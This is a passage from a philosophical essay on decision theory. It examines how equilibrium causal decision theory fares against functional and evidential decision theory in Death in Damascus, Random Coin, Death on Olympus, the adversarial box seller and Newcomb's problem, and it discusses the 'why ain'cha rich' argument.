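| 1 | 0% | 0 | −120 |

The equilibrium odds are 30% in every row, because Death's overall chance of being in Aleppo always equals the agent's chance of fleeing. They happen to be the best odds when q is one half. An agent who knows q and acts on the equilibrium odds ignores a fact that considerably affects how well she does.

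### Handing the choice to an outside device

In his main argument, Armstrong tries to show that equilibrium CDT cannot consistently ignore this. He changes the problem in a way that he thinks should make no causal difference. The agent now outputs a number X between 0 and 1 instead of choosing a city, and a random process draws another number, Z, uniformly from the same range. She flees if Z is less than X. Setting X to 0 is the same as staying, setting it to 1 is the same as fleeing, and setting it to 0.3 gives her a 30% chance of fleeing. The randomness is now outside her, but she knows how Z is distributed. Death foresees both numbers, so he goes to Aleppo exactly when she does.

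Armstrong then has the agent consider each setting in turn. When she considers X = x, she comes to expect Death to be in Aleppo if and only if Z is less than x. Death then always finds her, and she pays the fare with probability x. With a $1 fare, the setting is worth −x, so the best setting is 0 and she stays in Damascus, as FDT recommends. Armstrong concludes that a causally irrelevant change has altered equilibrium CDT's verdict.

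He considers how the equilibrium theorist could avoid this result. The agent could be uncertain which setting she will output and treat Death as drawing his own setting from the same distribution. If Death also knows Z, she survives only when Z falls between her setting and his. She therefore does best when the possible settings are as far apart as they can be, so she outputs 0 with probability 1001/2000 and 1 with probability 999/2000, which restores the original verdict.

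Armstrong objects that this is how to deal with Average Death, who knows the distribution but not the setting. The agent knows that she faces the real Death, and Armstrong thinks that Joyce's own principle of Full Information requires her to use this knowledge and return to valuing each setting at −x.

Armstrong also thinks the proposal doesn't give the right answer for Average Death, against whom the best probability of fleeing is 1999/4000. To reach that figure, the agent has to choose the distribution itself, which adds another layer to the problem. He finds these layers clunky and thinks it is simpler to say that equilibrium CDT is unstable when the agent steps back in this way, and that FDT is the complete theory.

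### The device with Death's forecast held fixed

The argument goes wrong where the agent changes her opinion of Death to suit each setting she considers. Under CDT, she has to compare the settings using a single opinion about what he foresaw. Suppose she thinks he foresaw the setting w. She survives if Z falls between x and w, which has a probability equal to the distance between them, so setting x is worth

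V|x − w| − cx

For three settings and the original payoffs, the values are:

| | Death foresaw 0 | Death foresaw 0.5 | Death foresaw 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She outputs 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| She outputs 0.5 | 499.5 | −0.5 | 499.5 |
| She outputs 1 | 999 | 499 | −1 |

Armstrong's values of 0, −0.5 and −1 run down the diagonal from the top left. An FDT agent compares these three numbers and outputs 0. A causal agent compares the numbers within a column. The diagonal entry is the lowest in every column, so if she is certain she will output a particular setting, she would rather output another.

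This is the same instability as in the original story, with the same equilibrium, in which she is 50.05% confident that she will output 0 and 49.95% confident that she will output 1. The device therefore doesn't change the verdict of equilibrium CDT if we apply the theory in the same way before and after the change. Armstrong gets a new verdict because he has changed the rule for valuing options.

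He anticipates the objection that his step is no longer causal and replies that "the whole equilibrium approach undermines the strictly causal aspect anyway." He thinks it would be daft to let the agent update on Average Death's knowledge of her distribution but not on Death's knowledge of her setting.

A causal agent updates on the setting if she learns what it is. If she became certain that she would output 0, she would become certain that Death was in Damascus. But she won't revise her opinion about where Death is merely because she is considering a setting. If she did, she would be using FDT or EDT.

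Armstrong's claim that the agent cannot tell the two predictors apart is also too strong. In his 2009 slides, Joyce counts information as relevant if taking it into account would change the causal expected utility of some available act. When the agent can only stay or flee, whether Death knows her choice or just her odds is not relevant in this sense, because her opinion about his location is the same either way. It is relevant if she can also toss a coin. Once she has decided to toss one with the equilibrium odds, tossing it is as good as staying or fleeing if Death knows only the odds, but worse than both if he foresees how the coin will land. The equilibrium agent can use this difference to evaluate the coin toss, but not to rank staying above fleeing.

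### Whether the agent chooses her probabilities

Armstrong writes as though the agent sets x directly and, according to equilibrium CDT, should set it to 999/2000. Levinstein and Soares read the theory similarly when they suppose that the agent will most want to toss a coin whose odds match her equilibrium beliefs.

The formula doesn't support this reading. When y is 0.4995, W(x, y) is 499.5 for every value of x. Setting the rate of change to zero therefore finds the opinion about Death that makes the agent indifferent between the two cities, not a best value of x. Joyce permits her to go to either city, and an agent who always stays in Damascus and saves her dollar does nothing wrong by his standard.

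In the slides, Joyce compares the agent's act probabilities to the game theorist Robert Aumann's "equilibrium in belief", where the probabilities in one player's mixed strategy are the other player's degrees of belief about what she will do. Joyce admits that the comparison has an obvious problem, because the agent has no opponent to hold those beliefs. He proposes that at equilibrium her act probabilities measure the relative strength of her motives for each act. On his view, she does not select these probabilities, and when she finally picks a city, her pick expresses no judgement that it is the better one. He sums this up as "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!"

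One can dispute how firmly this separates a belief from a choice. Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that much of the debate over whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts is terminological. They think Joyce's position depends on how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". If x measures something like a partial intention, treating x as under the agent's control is less of a mistake than it would be if x were an ordinary prediction.

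Joyce also gives some support to Armstrong's figure. He says the agent will behave *as if* she were randomising with her equilibrium probabilities, to the extent that the strength of her motives alone determines what she does. If so, 49.95% is a reasonable forecast of how often equilibrium agents flee, even though the theory does not require any of them to aim for that frequency.

### What it costs to keep the forecast fixed

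A causal theorist must reject the premise that, when the agent considers an option, she may suppose that Death foresaw it. Death has already chosen his city and nothing she does will change his choice, so a comparison in which his city varies with hers does not measure what her acts would cause. The same reasoning supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and anyone who accepts it there can consistently accept it here.

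An agent who follows equilibrium CDT can lose more than the dollar in Armstrong's example. With the $400 fare, equilibrium CDT values staying and fleeing at 300 each, so on Joyce's view the agent may either stay or pay $400 to travel to Aleppo, although she is certain before she leaves that Death will be wherever she goes. She knows that if she flees she will die $400 poorer than if she stays, but CDT gives this comparison no weight. A causal decision theorist can reply that if she stays, she misses a chance to survive that was worth $600 after the fare. That is correct on the causal reading, but it is hard to see this as a reason to treat the two acts as equally good.

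A causal theorist could try to break the tie, for example with the test that Dmitri proposed in his comments on Schwarz's post, which is to choose the act that would give the agent the best news about how much difference her choice makes. If she stays, she will think that fleeing would have been 600 better, and if she flees, she will think that staying would have been 1,400 better. The test therefore favours staying, and in general it does so by twice the fare. This matches FDT's verdict against a perfect predictor. Each comparison holds Death's location fixed, but the test then ranks the acts by what each would reveal about Death, so a theorist who adopts it adds a consideration that causal expected utility leaves out.

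## Cases in which causal reasoners predictably do worse

In Death in Damascus, Joyce permits an equilibrium agent to stay where she is, which avoids the cost of the journey. But in Random Coin, Death on Olympus and the adversarial offer, every act that equilibrium CDT permits leaves her worse off on average than the act that FDT recommends, as long as the predictor foresees how she will break the tie.

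### Random Coin

Random Coin comes from Arif Ahmed's article "Dicing with Death" (2014). In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the journey to Aleppo is free, and the agent has the third option of paying $1 for a truly random coin and using it to choose her city. Death foresees whether she will buy the coin but can only guess how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he foresees her city perfectly. Her life is again worth $1,000 to her.

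| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 499 | 499 |

Let d be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − d) and fleeing 1,000d. The two values add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more whatever she believes. The coin is worth 499, so CDT never recommends it.

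Deliberation does not change this. *On Dicing with Death*, Lu's dissertation defending CDT, shows that the only equilibrium gives each city a probability of one half and the coin zero, because buying the coin is always worse than choosing the better city. Even an agent who is certain that she will buy the coin would prefer not to. She thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so staying would give her the same chance of survival for free.

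Everyone who refuses the coin dies, while half of those who buy it live. An FDT agent takes Death's location to depend on what her decision procedure outputs, so she values staying and fleeing at 0 and the coin at 499. She buys it, and would do so at any price below $500. An EDT agent would do the same. Buying is still better on average if Death foresees a direct choice of city with any probability r above 50.1%, because those who refuse then average 1,000(1 − r), which is less than 499.

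Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would refuse the coin in real life. They concede in a note that another version of CDT might recommend buying it.

### The tie-breaker as a free coin

Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death*, a blog post named after Ahmed's article. At equilibrium the agent is evenly torn between the cities, so something other than deliberation has to break the tie. From her point of view, whatever breaks it works like a fair coin, and she gets it for nothing. Schwarz argues that how well she does depends on what Death can foresee. These are his four cases, with his payoffs converted to dollars:

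| What Death can foresee | Average for an undecided causal agent | Average for an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 500 | 499 |
| Only the coin | 500 | 0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better whenever the tie-breaker is unpredictable, but the comparison is uneven because only the causal agent can use the free tie-breaker. An evidential or FDT agent who could also let it decide would do so, and would average 500 too. In any case, Random Coin stipulates that Death foresees the city of anyone who doesn't buy the coin, so he must be able to foresee the tie-breaker.

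Schwarz finds no stable state against such a Death. Indecision and settling on a city are unstable, as they are without the coin, and an agent who has settled on the coin would rather save the dollar. He suggests that decision theory may not determine what to do here, or that it may need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. One such rule ranks each state by its value to an agent who is in it. Being settled on either city is worth 0 and being settled on the coin is worth 499, so under this rule she should buy the coin.

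This rule would bring CDT into line with its rivals by making it follow EDT wherever there is no equilibrium. The rule uses the value each act has for an agent who is certain she will perform it. That value equals the act's evidential value, because her probability for each state then equals her probability for that state given the act. A causal theorist could adopt the rule and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is stable and she doesn't need the rule.

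Schwarz also questions the intuition that buying the coin is obviously right. Suppose the agent must give up her arms to get it. EDT still recommends tossing the coin if she would rather live without arms than die. But if she is fairly sure that she will toss it, she thinks Death had to guess which city to wait in, so going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival and let her keep her arms. He suggests that people may think tossing the coin must be rational only because going to either city clearly isn't, but perhaps no option is rational.

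Lu doubts that Death could have the powers that Ahmed gives him. Lu argues that Death has no record of the agent in a comparable situation from which to extrapolate, and that by simulating her reasoning he would learn only that she reaches the equilibrium, where she has no reason to prefer either city. This argument seems to confuse what the agent can foresee with what Death can foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that an agent may follow CDT and break ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. A simulation that included the rule would let Death predict which city she would choose, even if she didn't think about the rule while deliberating.

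Lu adds that CDT would be right even if Death had these powers, and uses two penalty kicks to explain why its advice seems wrong. In the first, a goalkeeper has saved 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar. She should use it, and CDT agrees, because it stops the goalkeeper from predicting her shot by watching her. In the second, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then scar her without helping her, and that people who want Death's victim to buy the coin are confusing the two situations.

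The example doesn't settle the matter. If the goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget score half the time, while the others score 1% of the time. For that reason, FDT recommends the gadget in both versions. Lu accepts that causal agents do badly here, but blames the situation, not the theory.

### Death on Olympus

Using the coin in Random Coin is not dominated, because it does better than staying if Death is in Damascus and better than fleeing if he is in Aleppo. Levinstein and Soares wanted a counterexample that no standard version of CDT could avoid, so in Death on Olympus they made the more profitable act dominated.

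The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has again predicted where she will be. If she escapes him, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she speaks with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
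|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Staying beats climbing in every column, by 1, 1,001 and 500, so its weighted average is higher however she weights the columns. Revising her beliefs therefore cannot make CDT recommend the climb. Climbing also fails a test of ratifiability, because if she had decided to climb, she would expect Death on Olympus and would rather be in either city. Equilibrium CDT leaves her evenly divided between Damascus and Aleppo, with each city worth 500 to her and the climb −1. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is Spohn's one-boxing version of CDT.

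An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever her decision procedure has her go. Each city is therefore worth 0 to her and the climb is worth 500, so she climbs. An EDT agent also climbs.

Climbing can pay even if Death makes mistakes. Suppose he is right with probability r whichever option the agent chooses. The averages are:

- either city: r × 0 + (1 − r) × 1,000 = 1,000(1 − r)
- Olympus: r × 500 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 501r − 1

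They are equal when 1,501r = 1,001, so r = 1001/1501, or about 66.7%. Above that accuracy, climbers do better on average.

| Death's accuracy | Average in either city | Average on Olympus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 500 |
| 90% | 100 | 449.9 |
| 66.7% | 333 | 333 |
| 50% | 500 | 249.5 |

The threshold applies when Death's error rate is the same for every choice. If Death foresaw 99% of climbs but only half of the decisions to go to a city, climbers would average 494.99 and those who went to a city would average 500, so an FDT agent would choose a city.

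A causal theorist can defend herself here much as she does in Newcomb's problem. If she stays in Damascus and dies there, climbing Olympus would have left her a dollar worse off. The climber got 500, but she would have got 1,000 in either city, because Death was already on Olympus. On this view, the climber did well because Death's prediction gave her better options, not because she chose well among them. Levinstein and Soares think the right answer is much clearer in their cases than in Newcomb's problem. But someone who takes both boxes already accepts that a dominated act can be more profitable, and she will probably say the same about Olympus.

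### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a problem in which a causal agent gives money to someone else, even though she could have walked away and lost nothing. They think this is worse in practice than missing a reward, as an agent does when she refuses to climb Olympus. A causal theorist can dismiss Newcomb's problem because she is unlikely ever to face it, but other people have an incentive to set up a problem in which she gives them money.

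A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about her average winnings and has no way to randomise that the seller can't foresee. The table shows her profit after paying for the box:

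| | Seller foresaw B1 | Seller foresaw B2 | Seller foresaw neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy B2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever box she buys, it contains money only if the seller's prediction was wrong, which happens 25% of the time, so her average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An FDT agent calculates the same average loss from buying, so it buys neither box, as EDT also recommends.

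A CDT agent keeps her opinion about the contents fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller foresaw B1, B2 and neither. Then:

- the probability that B1 is full is p₀ + p₂
- the probability that B2 is full is p₀ + p₁

The two boxes' probabilities of being full add up to 1 + p₀, because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. At least one box is therefore full with probability one half or more, and buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Since buying neither is worth nothing, CDT tells her to buy a box. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

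Oesterheld and Conitzer do not discuss equilibrium CDT separately, but their inequality applies to it because the inequality holds for any beliefs the buyer might have, including those she holds at equilibrium. There she gives equal probability to buying each box and none to buying neither, and she values each box at $0.50 or more. On Joyce's view she may then pick either box. If the seller foresees her pick 75% of the time, she loses $0.25 on average.

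The paper does discuss a theory that tells the buyer to choose only ratifiable acts, but none of her three options is ratifiable. If she has decided to buy B1, she expects the money to be in B2, and vice versa. If she has decided to buy neither, she expects money in both boxes and wants to buy one. Choosing a box by tossing an unpredictable coin would be ratifiable, with an average gain of 50 cents. But it would not be ratifiable if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, because once the buyer had decided to toss the coin, she would rather buy nothing.

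In another variant, the seller can exploit all causal agents who can toss a coin. She watches the buyer and empties the boxes if she sees the buyer randomise. Tossing a coin would *cause* the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends against it, and the buyer buys a box without randomising.

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. If she predicts which box the buyer will take with probability ½ + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other box. With an accuracy of 51%, she could put in $2.02. The buyer would expect to gain at least a cent but would lose about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people are this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. They add that a seller could predict a deterministic program perfectly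 if she had its source code.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that he defends a different theory from this CDT, which he takes to use the agent's beliefs from before she deliberated. On his version, an act must have the highest expected utility when she chooses it. She therefore can't rationally settle on buying a box or on buying neither, and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, the agent makes a profit and does better than an evidential agent. If the seller can, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that she should buy a box in that case, and thinks buying neither is intuitively better.

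In a related post, Schwarz suggested calling the theory that relies on initial beliefs "strawman CDT". His complaint is fair, but correcting those beliefs is not enough to stop the loss. The buyer also has to reject Skyrms's assumption that indecision is worth the average of the acts she is torn between, and she needs a further reason to walk away, because CDT still ranks at least one of the boxes above walking away.

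### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer in the adversarial offer loses only on average. Since the two sides disagree about how to calculate an average, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the problem so that she is certain to lose. They call this a Dutch book, the usual name for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

On Sunday, the seller predicts what the buyer will choose when offered the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The seller has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday. The buyer could be sure of losing nothing by refusing both offers.

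A causal agent pays the 20 cents. On Monday, she predicts Tuesday's choice as an outside observer would. She expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she prefers to pay 20 cents. On Tuesday she would judge buying a box differently, because she would hold her opinion about the boxes fixed while comparing her options. An EDT agent who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the fault seems to lie in the choice that CDT recommends on Tuesday. An FDT agent expects to buy neither box and refuses both offers.

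The agent's influence over the boxes' contents does not change between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller filled them before either choice. All that changes is whether she regards buying a box as a future act or a present one. A causal theorist might answer that rational agents often want different things at different times. For example, before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a causal agent would pay to commit to one-boxing, and afterwards she prefers to take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is not a serious problem for the causal theorist, because in Newcomb's problem, unlike the seller's case, the agent has lost her influence over box B in the meantime.

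The discrepancy disappears if she carries out on Tuesday the plan she would have committed to on Monday. A plan to buy neither box costs nothing, so she would never pay 20 cents to cancel the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT and raise two difficulties. It does not help in the original offer, where there is no earlier choice, and it can make irrelevant choices matter. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. She takes one box, because that is the best plan as judged from Thursday. Without the peppermint choice, she would take both. Rothfus's *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022) also has the agent evaluate whole plans, in response to a related sequential problem by Jack Spencer.

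Schwarz thinks that the 20 cents are well spent if the buyer knows that she is inclined to make the mistake of buying a box. He is more troubled by a problem that Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. She has put nothing in the box that she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A:

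| What she expects to do | Contents of A | Contents of B | Result if she keeps A | Result if she swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Swap A for B | −100 | 0 | −100 | −60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both rows, so it is a stable choice, and equilibrium CDT recommends it. The agent then pays $60 for an empty box, a loss that is certain if the predictor never makes mistakes. An evidential agent avoids this loss by keeping her box. FDT also recommends keeping, since it values keeping at 0 and swapping at −60. A causal theorist can reply that the adversarial offer has no equilibrium, but she cannot say this about the second choice.

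According to Schwarz, Gallow compares the agent at different times to separate people who ruin a common pasture even though each acts rationally. Schwarz objects that this can't happen among people who care only about the group's total, and the agent cares about the same total at both stages. He prefers to treat the case like Newcomb's problem. The predictor leaves the first box empty for someone who will keep it and puts a $100 debt in it for someone who will swap, so she puts the causal agent in a worse position from the start. He also points out that the puzzle depends on the predictor foreseeing the first choice, and CDT offers no equilibrium for that choice.

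### Repairs that keep the dominance principle

Much of the causal theorist's defence depends on whether the predictor can foresee how the agent will break a tie. The table compares average results in the three main cases. Death is always right about anything he can foresee, and the seller is right 75% of the time if she can foresee the pick.

| | Equilibrium CDT, tie-breaker unforeseen | Equilibrium CDT, tie-breaker foreseen | Act that FDT recommends |
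|---|---|---|---|
| Random Coin | 500 | 0 | 499 |
| Death on Olympus | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Adversarial offer | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

If the tie-breaker were always unpredictable, causal agents would do no worse than FDT agents, though an FDT agent who could use it would do equally well. But Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also works for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. They doubt that a causal theorist can dismiss such cases as irrelevant, because philosophers use Newcomb's problem, which is very similar, to argue *for* CDT.

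When the predictor does foresee the pick, the usual defence of two-boxing does not cover all three cases. A two-boxer can say that, given what was in the boxes, one-boxing would have been worse. An agent who dies in Damascus can also say that climbing Olympus would have been worse. But if she dies there after refusing the coin, she has to admit that buying it would have been worth 499. An agent who has bought a box thinks that buying neither would probably have left her a dollar better off. In the coin and box cases, the agent's own causal comparison after choosing favours the act that FDT recommended.

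Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a rule that lets a causal theorist buy the coin and turn down the boxes without ever choosing a dominated act. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of assigning each state a single probability. On one set B1 is probably empty, and on another B2 is. She judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better on every set.

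Under the same rule, she would buy Ahmed's coin, because it is worth 499 wherever Death is, while each city looks close to worthless on some set. She would not go up Olympus. The rule's drawback is that it does not depend on whether Death predicts her. An agent who had no idea where Death was would also pay for the coin, even if Death had never tried to predict her.

Other causal theorists appeal to risk aversion. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses it to answer the Frustrater, a case by Spencer and Ian Wells that closely resembles the adversarial offer. A sufficiently risk-averse buyer would turn down an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. Risk aversion doesn't help in Random Coin, however, because an agent at equilibrium gives herself the same chance of survival with or without the coin and saves a dollar by going without it. Solomon accepts that risk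 aversion cannot be a complete answer and regards pure instability as an open problem for causal theorists.

Schwarz's ranking of unstable states also gives FDT's verdict about the coin and the boxes. But in Death on Olympus it recommends climbing, because being settled on climbing is worth 500 and being settled on either city is worth 0. To keep the dominance principle, a causal theorist would have to exclude dominated acts before using the ranking. That would leave her with the two cities, where she dies and gets nothing, while those who climb get 500. She would have to defend this result as she defends forgoing the million in Newcomb's problem.

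## Newcomb's problem and whether earning more shows that a choice is rational

A causal theorist who refuses to climb Olympus defends her choice the same way she defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where equilibrium CDT and FDT disagree most plainly. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, equilibrium CDT agents take both boxes and average $11,000, while FDT agents take one and average $990,000. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart, since two-boxers can foresee these results as well as anyone.

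### The argument from wealth

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes two versions of the argument. The first concerns expected returns:

1. In Newcomb's problem, only one-boxing maximises expected return.
2. An option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return.
3. So one-boxing is the only rational option.

The expected return on an option is the average payoff given that the agent chooses it, which is its evidential value. The second premise therefore just states EDT, and a causal theorist has no reason to accept it. An FDT theorist has to reject it too, because it implies that an agent should pay in XOR Blackmail.

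Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem and CDT does not.

An FDT theorist can make the same argument for FDT instead of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had to hide from their children. Defenders of EDT also rely heavily on the argument. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that it is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

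Nobody disputes the first premise of the second version. The disagreement is about the second.

### The reply that one-boxers had better opportunities

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Gibbard and Harper had already given this reply, and Joyce endorsed it in a 1999 book.

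Wells uses a problem he calls Bluecomb to argue that earning more does not show that a choice is rational. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and usually gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he gives up $1,000 every month by leaving the other box, while Green gets as much as he can. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is like Bluecomb if the predictor uses a brain scan that detects some property common among one-boxers. In both problems, he argues, one agent is rich because he had the chance to win $1,000,000.

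FDT gives the same verdict as Wells on Bluecomb, since an agent's decision procedure doesn't affect the colour of her eyes. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem is similar. They accept that some problems unfairly reward a bad way of deciding. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. Agents who use it do very well if a predictor rewards exactly those who use it. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects an agent to do, however the agent decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

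The FDT theorist therefore uses the argument from wealth in one problem and the causal reply to it in another. Suppose an agent has never seen her own eyes and faces a predictor who goes by eye colour. One-boxers in her population are far richer on average, because nearly all of them have brown eyes. FDT still recommends two-boxing, so an evidentialist can ask the FDT agent why she isn't rich. She would have to answer that brown-eyed people had better opportunities. She could add that a group made up only of FDT agents, half of them brown-eyed, would average $1,000 more than a similar group of EDT agents. Whether the argument from wealth favours EDT or FDT therefore depends on whose earnings we average.

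Lewis did not think that his reply would move a one-boxer. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrationality pay, and he concluded that they could not. Imagine a predictor who announces that he will leave the million just when he foresees the choice that EDT calls irrational. Let m₁ be the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and m₂ the same probability given that she takes both. EDT favours one-boxing when m₁ exceeds m₂ by more than 0.001. There are three cases:

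- If the difference is less than 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it. Then m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ close to 0, and the difference is far more than 0.001.
- If the difference is more than 0.001, two-boxing is irrational, so he rewards that. Then m₁ is close to 0 and m₂ close to 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If the difference is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational and he never leaves the million. Then both probabilities are close to 0, and they cannot differ as supposed.

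An evidential agent cannot knowingly face a predictor who rewards choices she regards as irrational, because the promised reward would make those choices rational by her standards. Lewis calls the result a standoff, since two-boxers and one-boxers can each consistently hold their own view of whether the wealth of one-boxers proves that one-boxing is rational.

The same proof applies to an FDT agent if the predictor models her decision procedure, because rewarding an output makes it the best output, but not if he bases his prediction on eye colour. In that case, she may know that people who make choices that are irrational according to FDT are usually the ones who find the million.

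### Cases in which evidential reasoners end up poorer

Causal theorists have also tried to turn the argument round. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius imagines that the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Mary must bet on one team before each game, and a perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. Her payoffs are:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
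| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

If Mary follows EDT and hears that she will win her bet, she expects 2 from betting on the Red Sox and 1 from betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects −1 from the Red Sox and −2 from the Yankees. She bets on the Red Sox either way and loses 0.7 per game on average. According to Arntzenius, a causal agent bets on the Yankees every time and earns an average of 0.7 per game.

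Ahmed and Price (2012) reply in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* that the example is subtly incoherent, and Wells also thinks it fails. An evidentialist can point out that among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better. People who bet on the Yankees come out ahead overall because they hear good news nine times in ten.

It's also unclear that an equilibrium CDT agent would behave as Arntzenius says. When she hears that she will lose, she is in a version of Death in Damascus, since the more she expects to bet on one team, the more she expects the other to win. Her only equilibrium is to be two thirds confident that she will bet on the Red Sox. When she hears that she will win, she could settle on either team. An FDT agent who compares always backing the Yankees with always backing the Red Sox will back the Yankees, so the example does not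 count against FDT. Her procedure affects what the predictor tells her but not who wins the game.

Wells tries to do better by giving everyone the same opportunities. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and she gets what is inside either way. Nobody would pay if that were the whole story. But after someone has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for it and sets a light accordingly:

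| | Forecast: she takes it for free | Forecast: she buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | Light on | Coin toss |
| Box holds the invoice | Coin toss | Light off |

She can look at the light for nothing before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an agent sees the light on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw it, and he would have turned the light off if the box had held the invoice. So buying is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is one chance in three that it holds the invoice, and she averages $2,667. If the light is off, buying averages −$3,667, but taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. An EDT agent who looks will therefore buy the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she expects to lose $2,000 on average this way, so she prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and then take the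 box for free, which averages −$1,000.

A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and averages $1,000. A fair coin determined the contents of both agents' boxes, so the EDT agent cannot attribute her lower earnings to worse opportunities. Wells therefore concludes that this version of the argument from wealth is sound.

An FDT agent does exactly as well as the causal agent, because the forecast influences only the light and buying the box costs $3,000 whatever is in it. So Wells's problem is evidence against EDT that an FDT theorist can welcome.

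His test also cannot decide between CDT and FDT in a single choice like Newcomb's. He uses "opportunities" to mean what Lewis called dependency hypotheses, the ways in which outcomes might depend on an agent's acts. If the output of her procedure makes no difference to which of these hypotheses is true, FDT gives them the same weights as CDT, and the two theories assign the same value to each option. When the theories assign different values, her opportunities depend on her output in FDT's sense, and defenders of the two theories disagree about whether she deserves credit for that.

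### Binding oneself in advance

Causal theorists agree that an agent should bind herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the predictor examines her, because the bond would then be a cause of the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, binding herself raises her average payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do it. Once the prediction has been made, the bond only costs her the $1,000 in the other box, so she should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to escape it.

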